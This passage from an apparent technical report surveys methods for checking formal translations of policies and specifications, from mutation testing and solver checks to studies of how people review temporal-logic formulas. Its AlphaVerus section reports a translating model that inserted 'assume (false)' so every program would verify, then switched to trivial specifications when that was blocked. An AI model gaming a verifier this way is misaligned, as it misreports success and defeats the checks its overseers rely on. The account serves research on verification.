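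Small samples add further uncertainty. A reviewer who finds 8 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate of about 22% to 61%. That range alone puts the number of real errors between 10 and 27. The formula also fails when the reviewer finds no real errors, because it then estimates that there are none, even if the reviewer missed most of the planted ones.

After someone plants an error by deleting a condition, a solver can check that the edited specification allows something the original did not. This check is useful because another rule may still enforce the deleted condition. When the reviewer is a language model, the batch should also contain rewrites that preserve the meaning, like claimcheck's controls. The company also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the rules.

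Separate estimates for omissions and wrong statements are more informative than a single total. Suppose the 20 planted errors were 10 of each, and the reviewer found 1 omission and 7 wrong statements. Suppose the 6 real errors they found were also 1 omission and 5 wrong statements. The separate estimates are then 10 real omissions and about 7 real wrong statements, so about 9 omissions and 2 wrong statements remain. An estimate based on one found omission is very rough, but it gives the company a reason to look for missing conditions, which the combined estimate of 15 real errors would not.

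## Test cases, loophole searches and solver checks

A test case describes one concrete situation and records whether the source rule allows it. The expected answer comes from the source rather than from the software, so the test can expose a condition in the source that is missing from both the formal rule and the program.

Only situations that the source rule forbids can show that a translation is too weak, because a weaker rule still allows everything the source rule allows. Verus-SpecGym includes wrong outputs in its hidden tests for the same reason.

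### Three cases the records rule must reject

The most useful forbidden cases break one condition each. In every case below, a record leaves the company without a court order, so a faithful translation rejects them all.

| Case | Approved | Anonymized | Logged | Rule without N | Rule with "A or N" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved it | no | yes | yes | rejects | allows |
| It still contains names | yes | no | yes | allows | allows |
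| Nobody logged it | yes | yes | no | rejects | rejects |
| All three conditions fail | no | no | no | rejects | rejects |

The last case is a poor test, although it looks like the most serious violation. Both weakened rules reject it because of the conditions they still have.

The first three cases catch more than these two mistakes. They catch any translation that allows any of the seven forbidden states, provided it has the right trigger and satisfying another condition never makes it forbid a transfer it allowed before. If we start with a forbidden transfer that such a translation allows and satisfy the missing conditions one at a time until only one is left, the translation still allows the transfer, which is now one of the three cases.

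These tests can still miss a narrowed trigger. If all three test transfers go by email, a rule that covers only email will reject them all. It helps to send one by email, one through a shared folder and one on a USB stick. To test the definition of anonymization, the file in that case could leave out names but include birth dates and postcodes. This would expose a program that treats deleting the name column as anonymization. The company should also add a court-ordered transfer that meets none of the conditions, to check that the rule still allows it.

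### Random tests of published specifications

Property-based testing generates cases like these automatically, so nobody has to think of them. A program produces many random inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. Programmers have used this method on code since 2000, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Yueyang Feng, 2026) describes how to use it on specifications.

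The method starts from a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. For each input-output pair, it checks whether the precondition admits the input, whether the postcondition accepts the correct output, and whether the postcondition rejects every other output. A specification that fails the last check is too weak. The method can't try every other output, so it generates some and reports any that the postcondition accepts.

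One of Feng's examples is a sorting contract that requires the result to be in increasing order and to contain every element of the input. For an empty list, the correct output is an empty list, but the generator soon tries [0] as the output, and the contract accepts it because nothing forbids extra elements.

Random outputs rarely reveal a weakness, so the program also makes small changes to the correct output. It flips a true-or-false value, adds a small amount to a number, or inserts or deletes an element of a list. For example, suppose the records rule had 20 requirements instead of three, and the translation lost one. Together with S and C, there would be 22 true-or-false statements and about four million possible states, only one of which would reveal the loss. Flipping one statement at random in a fully compliant transfer would reveal it one time in 22.

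Feng reports results for two benchmarks of Lean programs, *Verina* (2025) and *CLEVER*. Both were demanding targets, because people had curated the Verina tasks by hand and CLEVER's designers had tried to avoid specifications with vacuous solutions. The tests covered 188 problems from Verina and the 104 from CLEVER that a script could convert to the right format. They flagged 13 of the Verina problems and 18 of the CLEVER problems, about 10.6% of the total.

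The random tests found between 25 and 28 weak specifications, or 9% to 10% of those tested, although Feng's post describes all 31 as too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the breakdown behind this range. In CLEVER, 16 of the 18 specifications were too weak, one problem had a faulty reference program, and one specification was possibly incorrect. In Verina, an AI prover called Aristotle helped raise the number of known defects to 16, of which 12 were weak postconditions.

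They also found the 13 Verina defects in nine minutes on a laptop, while using Aristotle to compare the benchmark's specifications with newly generated ones took about eight hours.

One of the weak Verina specifications is for a function that finds the last position of a value in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the value is absent. The specification has one requirement for results of zero or more and another for a result of exactly −1. No requirement applies to −2, so a program that returns −2 for every input would pass verification. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time could easily miss that neither covers results below −1.

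### What the random tests missed

A later audit found many more faults in CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own specification for each of the 161 problems and try to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's version. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to explain why. They concluded that 80 of the benchmark's specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

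Eighteen out of 80 is not a fair estimate of the share of faults that random testing finds, because the tests covered only 104 of the problems and many of the 80 faults are not weaknesses. In 15 of the 80, for example, the specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q", which usually makes a specification too strong. But the difference between 18 and 80 is large enough that a specification with no reported counterexample should still be treated with suspicion.

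The faulty specifications often didn't prevent verification either. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 produced verified programs for 34 of the benchmark's faulty specifications, and the one using GPT-5.4 did so for 33. This happened more often when the fault weakened the specification.

Random tests can find only faults that show up on the inputs they use. When Feng and colleagues tested their own specification generator, seven faulty specifications passed an LLM judge, and random testing caught two of them. Three of the other five imposed a false restriction in an edge case that none of the test cases reached.

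The check for other outputs also assumes that each input has only one right output. Feng's post notes that this assumption fails for some programming tasks. Like Clover's similar requirement, the assumption rarely holds for policies.

### Asking a model to find a loophole

A model can also search for weaknesses in a specification by trying to exploit them. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates verified programs from Dafny to Verus and includes such a search. The system reuses successful translations as examples for later ones, so an undetected weak specification can lead the model to write more of them.

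After a translated program passes the verifier, the system gives an "exploit model" only the program's specification and prompts it to write a simple, often trivial, program that satisfies the specification, such as one that returns an empty list. The model makes 32 attempts, and if any of them verifies, the system discards the translation. For example, if the specification for an array task omits the condition on the array's length, a program that returns an empty array passes.

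The exploit model uses no test cases or reference answers, and the verifier confirms each loophole. Over the whole run, the system collected 247 accepted translations and 579 pairs, each containing a specification and an exploit that passed verification. Several exploits may concern the same specification, so the pairs may include fewer than 579 weak specifications.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed the exploit search together with two other filters, a list of forbidden commands and a model that compares each translation with its source, and ran the system on 100 programs. The number of "successful" translations rose, mainly because the translating model started using "assume (false)", a debugging command that makes any program verify. It used the command once at first and soon put it in every program. A simple text search would have caught this. When the researchers blocked such commands,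 the model used other tricks, including trivial specifications, which the exploit search is meant to catch. The experiment supports having filters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the exploit search or show how many weak specifications it finds.

For the records rule, the search would need a different instruction, because a gateway that never sends anything satisfies even the faithful translation. The exploit model should receive the policy and try to write a gateway that breaks it while satisfying the formal rule. Against the rule without N, it could submit a gateway that approves and logs each transfer but leaves the names in. The verifier would confirm that the gateway satisfies the formal rule, but a person or another model would have to confirm that it breaks the policy. *AlphaVerus* does not test this version of the search. This search also depends on the exploit model noticing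 the word "anonymized", although a model looking for a violation may read the policy more carefully than one asked whether a translation is complete.

### Comparing several translations

If two translations of the same rule differ, at least one needs attention, and a solver can find where they differ. Suppose one model translates the records rule faithfully and another omits N. The solver returns the only state where the two formulas differ, an approved and logged transfer that contains names. A person can then check that transfer against the policy without first deciding which formula is right.

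VERIMED, Hall and Eiers's system for the dialysis requirements, makes this comparison for every pair among five translations of each requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced all five, at a setting that makes its output more varied. The translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). For example, two requirements set different air limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL per minute, and the translations disagreed at exactly 200.

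VERIMED then had the model rewrite each of the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. This worked every time, but agreement on the new text doesn't show that it means the same as the old. One requirement says that a pump gives an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate", which drops the volume option, and it applies more narrowly, only while the patient is connected and delivery is active. A solver that compares the new translations with one another can't detect this change, so the user should compare the new wording, which VERIMED displays, with the original.

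*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which also compares translations, but of customers' questions and a chatbot's answers rather than of the policy. The policy is already in logical form. Three models separately translate each question and answer, and a solver compares the results. By default, ARc approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the formal policy implies the answer.

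The researchers tested ARc on 563 question-and-answer pairs, each three times, using formal policies that nobody had corrected by hand.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 of 558 | 317 of 1,131 | 7.8% |
| Three translations that agree | 10 of 558 | 169 of 1,131 | 5.6% |
| Three LLM judges that agree | 30 of 558 | 366 of 1,131 | 7.6% |

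An and colleagues emphasize that "soundness" rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but it cut correct approvals by almost half. Approvals became only slightly more reliable, and that difference could easily be due to chance. For a company that sends unapproved answers to a human agent, fewer wrong approvals may still be worth the extra work.

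Agreement between the three translations can't reveal a clause missing from the formal policy, because ARc checks all of them against that same policy. Suppose the policy has lost N, and a chatbot tells an employee to send an approved and logged file that still contains names. The solver would find that this answer contradicts the faithful rule. Without N, it would find the answer consistent with the policy, though not implied by it, even if all three models had translated the answer perfectly.

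To protect the policy itself, a company would have to translate it several times, as VERIMED does with its requirements. This can raise many false alarms. On the 80 CLEVER problems whose reference specifications and definitions were sound, Claude wrote an acceptable specification for 77 over two runs but matched the reference for only 61. Most of the mismatches that Sosso and colleagues studied came from different but defensible readings, often about inputs at the edge of the permitted range.

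### When the translators make the same mistake

Comparing translations works only if they don't all lose the same clause. Suppose three translators each drop "anonymized" 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three drop it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause makes all three translators drop the clause. For example, the policy may word the condition unusually, or the vocabulary may have no name for it. Each translator still drops the clause 10% of the time overall, and the remaining mistakes are independent.

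| | Independent mistakes | Shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A given translator drops the clause | 10% | 10% |
| All three drop it | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All three agree | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| The clause is missing when all three agree | 0.14% | 5.8% |

With the shared cause, the loss stays hidden about 50 times as often, even though no translator has become less accurate. The three also agree more often, so a company that judged its translators by their rate of agreement would prefer the worse set. Adding translators doesn't help much if they share the cause. Ten of them would still all drop the clause in 5% of cases, while ten independent translators would almost never do so.

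No study has measured how often different models drop the same clause from a policy, so the 5% is only an illustration. There is some evidence that repeated attempts by one model are far from independent. GPT-5.3-Codex failed about 43% of the contest tasks in each of its three runs. If its failures had been independent, it would have failed about 8% of tasks in all three runs, but it failed 24%, though not necessarily in the same way each time. Some tasks are harder than others, which also makes failures overlap.

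The CLEVER audit is more encouraging. It found 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition, and any of the three agents produced a specification provably equivalent to the benchmark's in only five of them. Those matching specifications had the same bug, used the same faulty definition, or were vacuous. But the audit compares models with human authors, whose mistakes were often slips in writing Lean. Two models that read the same awkward sentence in a policy may well make more similar mistakes.

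The vacuous matches occurred because, for some input, no program could satisfy either specification, which made the two count as equivalent. A solver likewise treats any two self-contradictory formulas as equivalent, so it should check each translation for contradictions before comparing them.

Besides using different models, a company could remove some shared causes of error by letting each translator choose its own vocabulary. Someone would then have to match the names before a solver could compare the formulas.

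### Solver tests for vacuity and redundancy

A solver can also examine a formal rule in isolation. The simplest vacuity test checks whether the rule's trigger can ever occur, and it would catch the transfer form that marks every transfer as court-ordered.

Engineers who verify computer hardware use a broader test, which Beer and others introduced in the 1990s and Kupferman and Vardi extended. It checks whether each part of a rule makes any difference to a particular system. If the system would still satisfy the rule with one part replaced by anything else, it satisfies the rule vacuously. To test N in the faithful records rule, the engineer replaces it with "false", so that the rule forbids every transfer without a court order. A working gateway makes such transfers and so violates the new rule, which shows that N matters. If the gateway satisfies the new rule, it never makes a transfer that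 the rule covers.

The rule without N also passes this test. Replacing either A or L with "false" makes the gateway fail, so every part of the rule makes a difference. The test can't replace N because N is no longer part of the rule.

VERIMED runs four solver tests on each set of requirements. The table shows how they apply to the records rule, assuming no other rule covers the same transfers.

| Test | Faithful rule | Rule without N | Trigger can never occur |
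|---|---|---|---|
| Can any state satisfy the rules together? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can the trigger occur? | yes | yes | no |
| Can anything violate the rule? | yes | yes | no |
| Do the other rules already enforce it? | no | no | yes |

The tests check for rules that conflict with others, never apply or add nothing. They detect the rule that does nothing, but give the same results for the faithful rule and the weakened rule without N, which has none of these defects.

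Hall and Eiers found the same limit in their experiments. They wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 dialysis requirements and put these into the full set one at a time. Every set remained consistent. One requirement calls for disconnection from the dialysis fluid and an alarm if the fluid is too cold, and even a faulty version that required the opposite caused no contradiction. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty formula with the original formula, and a company translating a new policy has no trusted formula to compare with.

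Consistency checks are better at catching translations that are too strong. ARc's translation of an airline's refund policy included the general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but missed exceptions listed elsewhere in the policy. When a test question described a passenger who had been denied boarding, the solver found a contradiction between two rules, which led the reviewers to the missing exception.

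Losing a requirement can even make a redundancy report look better. Suppose the company also has a rule that marketing exports must be anonymized unless a court orders them. The faithfully translated records rule already enforces this, so the solver reports the marketing rule as redundant. If the translation drops N from the records rule, the marketing rule is no longer redundant and the warning disappears. An engineer who had seen the earlier warning could ask why it disappeared, but one who saw only the weakened version's report would find nothing to investigate.

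## How well people review formal specifications

Most of the methods described so far rely on a person's judgment. Someone has to decide whether a surviving mutant breaks the policy, or which of two formulas is right when a solver finds that they differ, and someone usually has to approve the final specification. In experiments, people often misjudged what a formula allows, even when they knew the logic. They seem to do better when they judge one concrete case at a time.

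### Judging rules for a game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Each rule is an STL formula that limits where blue may go and when. Participants saw a map and a formula and had to decide whether every plan that obeys the formula wins the game.

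Reviewers could answer that the formula is valid, that no plan can satisfy it, or that some plan satisfies it but lets blue lose. If the source rule is "blue must win", a formula that allows a loss is too weak.

The researchers recruited most participants from a pool of volunteers at MIT and also invited formal-methods research groups. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 of the 60 cases. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, with a bonus for the best scores.

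On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

The formulas appeared in three formats: raw symbols, indented English with one statement per line, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores. Longer and more deeply nested formulas weren't significantly harder either, though none was very long. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were far shorter than those in any real system.

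Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal-logic specifications as something people can interpret. None had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

### Approving rules that allow a loss

Participants were more often right than wrong about valid formulas (d = 0.82), but the opposite was true for weak formulas, which allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Here d is the average number of right answers minus the average number of wrong answers, divided by a standard deviation. By convention, an effect is large if d is above 0.8 or below −0.8.

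Some of the wrong answers about weak formulas may have come from people who noticed a problem but chose "no plan can satisfy it". Still, the researchers found a general tendency to approve. They suggest that people may look for one plan that obeys the formula and wins, and stop when they find it. Finding one doesn't show whether blue can also lose, which is what people had to determine.

The same habit would hide a missing condition in the records rule. Without N, the rule allows 26 of the 32 possible states, and the policy allows 25 of those. A reviewer who imagines a transfer that the formula permits will probably think of a lawful one, such as sending a file that is approved, anonymized and logged. The faithful rule permits that transfer too, so the example can't reveal the missing condition.

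People more familiar with formal methods tended to give slightly more right answers, with a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But people with this background were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. With only 13 people, the test could have missed a small difference in confidence, but the difference would have to be large for a company to use an expert's doubts to decide which rules need a second look.

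Siu and colleagues describe older experiments by Vinter and others on Z, another specification language. Trained computer scientists sometimes made errors because they reasoned about the real things that a formula's names referred to instead of following the logic. A reviewer who sees a predicate called "anonymized" may similarly think about what the company does with names and overlook what the formula requires. In Vinter's experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

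### Asking reviewers for examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people review formulas better if they have to produce examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas for a similar game, in which a blue player must reach a goal within 30 steps and keep away from red players. This time they could answer only that blue always wins or that blue could lose.

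Two of the three groups had to draw plans on the map before answering, while the control group answered without drawing any. To approve a formula, participants had to draw three plans that obeyed it and won, and to reject it, one plan that obeyed it and lost. In one of the two drawing groups, a program checked each plan against the formula and did not accept plans that violated it.

| Group | Right answers | Average time | People who gave up |
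|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Examples without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

These comparisons exclude four other participants, who thought aloud while they worked. The accuracy and time figures also exclude the eight people who gave up, for instance by rushing or drawing meaningless plans.

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time without a clear benefit. The 65% isn't evidence of improvement over the earlier 45%, because guessing gives 50% here, with two possible answers, but only 33% in the earlier case, with three.

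Many participants misunderstood what the formulas permitted. In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the formula they were supposed to obey. When a formula allowed a loss, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the formula than were those who correctly rejected it. Some correct rejections were therefore based on a losing plan that the formula forbids. A reviewer who rejects a weak translation for a mistaken reason may change the wrong clause when trying to fix it.

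The tendency to approve did not clearly reappear in this study, which had fewer participants and asked each of them fewer questions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid formulas. The evidence for an approval bias therefore consists of one study that found a large effect and one that found no significant effect.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing plans may have focused people too much on a small part of what a formula allows. The instructions may have added to this, since they let people approve a formula after three winning plans, even though no number of winning plans can prove that it is safe. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. For the records rule, a reviewer would imagine an employee who wants to sell customers' names and ask which transfers the formula would allow.

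The researchers also suggest that software could show reviewers the edge cases. STL makes this fairly natural, because it can measure both whether a behaviour satisfies a formula and by what margin. A tool could search for behaviours that only just comply and show a varied selection. They haven't tested this.

### From a game to a statute

Reviewing a translated law is easier than these games in one respect, because the reviewer can compare the formula with the source text one clause at a time. Participants in the games had only a goal and had to work out how the formula, the map and the rules of play combined.

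In other respects the law is harder. It is longer, it refers to definitions and exceptions elsewhere, and people may disagree about what it means, whereas every question in the games had one right answer. Half of the formulas in the first game were faulty or impossible to satisfy, but if only one translated rule in twenty is faulty, a reviewer will see long runs of good ones, which could strengthen any habit of approving.

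The participants also differed from people who review specifications in practice. Most were new to both the logic and the task, and they risked only a smaller payment. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work includes looking for cases that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. They may do better than formal-methods experts, but neither experiment recruited them.

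Specialists had missed a few weak specifications in the mutation study of Dafny programs and in Lahiri's comparison with human labels, even though the programs were short. Researchers did these reviews for other reasons, but the results provide some evidence about specifications written by models.

### Operators that readers add or ignore

Other researchers have studied which parts of a formula people misread. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began *Little Tricky Logic* (2023) after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly. Nobody in the audience noticed, although many of them knew some LTL.

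One study surveyed students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL). When describing a formula in English, the students were wrong 23% to 24% of the time and the researchers 15%. When writing a formula from an English sentence, the students were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. The formulas were simple and described three coloured lights or the parts of a toy locomotive.

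People often ignored the operators "always" and "eventually", or added them where they didn't belong. They more often left an operator out when writing, and more often supplied one that wasn't there when reading. Someone who forgets "always" when writing a rule may therefore fail to notice when a model omits it.

One formula in the survey means "if red is on at the start, then red is on three moments later". Four researchers and twelve students read an "always" into it, as if it applied whenever red came on. Only about 17 of the 29 researchers would have seen this question, because each was shown a random selection.

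This misreading would hide a serious weakening in the logging rule, □(S → ◇L). Without its □, the rule covers only a record sent at the first moment, and every later transfer can go unlogged. A reader who mentally adds "whenever" will still read the formula as the rule the company intended. Back-translators can make a similar mistake by restoring a condition that the formula lacks.

Some readers took a formula to be weaker than it was. About half of one class believed that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened, which standard LTL doesn't allow. A reviewer with this belief could approve a formula that is too strong because it requires y, when the source only mentions y as a possibility.

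*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a later survey, collected more than 3,000 answers from students and from researchers at a symposium. Some questions used a version of LTL for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers for each question type.

| Group | Does this run satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula | Write a formula |
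|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Trained students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups didn't all receive the same questions, and some of the researchers were answering in a hurry. In every row, however, people made the fewest mistakes on questions about a single run and the most when writing a formula. The type of question explains part of this, since a guess about a single run has an even chance of being right, while a guess at a description is almost never right.

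Some of the wrong formulas were silent weakenings. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote a formula that is true if red is on at some point and never comes on after that. This allows red to come on any number of times before that point. Eight of the 24 answers with this mistake came from the symposium, where respondents often answered the same question for both versions of LTL. If a company's rule were that each approval covers exactly one transfer, the same mistake would allow any number of transfers under one approval, as long as they eventually stopped. People who write such a formula themselves would probably also accept it from a model.

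### Formulas that look like English

One way to avoid misread symbols is to write specifications in restricted English. HanforPL, a language used for engineering requirements, consists of fixed sentence patterns, each with an exact meaning in logic. A typical requirement is "if R holds, then S holds after 1 time unit", where R and S are conditions and the requirement applies at all times.

Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, tested whether people's understanding of sentences written in such a language matches their formal meaning. For each of 17 patterns, survey participants judged whether the system behaviours shown in four timing diagrams satisfied the requirement, answering 68 questions in all. The participants in the first experiment were mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers,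 many with links to the car industry.

In most of the cases that matter in practice, people's intuition matched the formal meaning. The exceptions were mainly phrases about timing and order, some of which also misled people with a background in logic. For example, "S previously held" could mean that S held immediately before or at any earlier time. HanforPL uses the second meaning, so a reader who assumes the first will think the requirement is stricter than it is.

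The language's designers had made a similar slip. "R holds after at most 10 seconds" means that R must become true within 10 seconds and stay true. But in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 10 seconds", S only has to be true briefly. Henkel and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to an oversight in extending the language. If the second pattern specified a dialysis machine's alarm, a single beep would satisfy it, although most nurses would expect the alarm to continue.

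A second experiment tested reworded patterns. Some became much easier to understand, but the rewording introduced new ambiguities, which the researchers consider less serious. A person reading a rule-based program's back-translation can therefore still infer a condition that the formula lacks.

HanforPL's results look better than those for the English format in the capture-the-flag game, but the difference may be due more to the questions than to the language. Henkel and colleagues asked whether a given behaviour satisfies a requirement, whereas Siu and colleagues asked whether any permitted behaviour could go wrong, so participants had to find the bad behaviour themselves.

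### Showing people cases where candidates differ

Several tools automate that search. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* presents PICK, which gets several candidate specifications from a language model and finds concrete cases that some candidates accept and others reject. The user says whether each case should be allowed, without having to read a formula. PICK works for LTL, access-control policies, and regular expressions, which describe patterns in text.

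In its developers' experiments, PICK worked significantly better than showing people the candidate specifications themselves, and it needed only a few cases to reach a result. This is the most encouraging evidence for human review, and it comes from people choosing among specifications that a model wrote.

ARTEMIS, a tool from Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the same idea to engineering requirements. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, describe how it works:

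1. A language model splits the requirement into pieces and suggests several versions of each piece in a restricted English that has an exact translation into LTL.
2. The user checks that the pieces together contain everything in the requirement and nothing else.
3. For each piece, the tool generates short runs of the system on which the versions disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each run.
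4. The tool discards every version that conflicts with an answer, until one remains or the rest no longer differ.

Under one Lockheed Martin requirement, an autopilot "shall latch" a pull-up manoeuvre in certain conditions. The model generated nine readings of this phrase, including that the pull-up starts immediately, at the next step, or eventually. Comparing the readings in pairs could take eight questions. ARTEMIS needed three because it asks about runs that about half of the remaining readings accept, so each answer removes about half of them.

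Mendoza and colleagues compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an earlier tool that works through candidates in pairs, on 218 real requirements. ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer runs on average, 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates, and up to 10.83 times fewer in the best case. It never needed more than 11 runs for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed 93 for one of them.

The users in this comparison were simulated by a program that accepted or rejected each run according to an expert's specification, so fatigue and misreading could not cause errors. Liu and colleagues also tested Monty, their tool for Java programs, with a simulated user that had the correct answer. These results show how many questions a user of each tool has to answer, but not how often people answer them correctly.

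A single wrong answer can eliminate the right candidate. If a person misjudges one run in twelve, as the researchers at the symposium did, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of answering all three of three questions correctly is 77%, and the chance of answering all eleven of eleven correctly is 38%. These numbers are only an illustration, because the symposium questions asked whether a run satisfies a formula rather than an English requirement. Even so, a tool should probably repeat important questions in another form or put them to a second person.

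*Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing* (2025) describes a method that prepares all the cases before an expert sees any of them. The cases are enough to tell the candidate specifications apart whatever the expert answers. Several people could therefore judge the same cases separately and compare their answers. The paper's main benchmark covers 28 requirements with 4 to 28 candidates each.

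### When every candidate lacks the same clause

These tools present users with questions only about cases on which the candidates disagree. If every candidate has lost the same condition, the omission causes no disagreement and so doesn't prompt a question.

Suppose a model produces three translations of the records rule, all of which omit "anonymized". Candidate 1 is otherwise faithful: (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L). Candidate 2 also omits the court exemption: S → (A ∧ L). Candidate 3 also omits the logging requirement: (S ∧ ¬C) → A.

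| Case in which a record is sent | Policy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and anonymized, not logged, no court order | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Court order, but none of the three conditions met | allows | allows | forbids | allows |
| Approved and logged, still contains names, no court order | forbids | allows | allows | allows |

The first case eliminates candidate 3, and the second eliminates candidate 2. The user answered both questions correctly, but the tool returns candidate 1, which allows customers' names to be disclosed. The tool never shows the third case, because all three candidates allow it. The company now has a weak rule and a record that a person approved it.

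PICK can report that no candidate fits the user's answers, which is a useful warning when all the candidates are wrong in different ways. It would give no warning here, because Candidate 1 agrees with the policy in 31 of the 32 states and nothing would prompt PICK to show the user the remaining one.

Sometimes none of the candidate specifications is right. For 31 of the 218 requirements in the ARTEMIS tests, the model produced no acceptable specification in up to 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added an expert's specification to the candidates so that every comparison included a right answer. Real users would not have that expert specification among their candidates.

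In ARTEMIS, the user checks the pieces against the original requirement, which could catch a lost clause. In one of the paper's examples, the user rejects a split because it has lost the conditions that the pilot is not in control and that there are no failures. Mendoza and colleagues treat the effort of this check as negligible because each piece is usually a phrase copied from the requirement, but they didn't test whether people notice when a phrase is missing. Automated judges that read clinical notes often failed at a similar task, and it isn't known whether people do better.

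Even a perfect check of the pieces wouldn't check their translations. If "approved, anonymized and logged" is one piece, the user will rightly accept it as complete. The model may then suggest ten translations that differ in timing but all require only approval and logging. The questions will be about timing, so the user will have no further chance to notice that anonymization is missing.

A tool could reduce this risk by adding stricter candidates. For each condition in the vocabulary that a candidate doesn't use, it could create a copy of the candidate that also requires that condition. One of these copies would be (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L ∧ N). To separate it from candidate 1, the tool would have to show an approved and logged transfer that still contains people's names, and ask whether the policy allows it. Most of the added conditions would be irrelevant, so the user would have to answer more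 questions. The method also fails if the vocabulary has no term for anonymization. Someone who knows the policy then has to write the case by hand.
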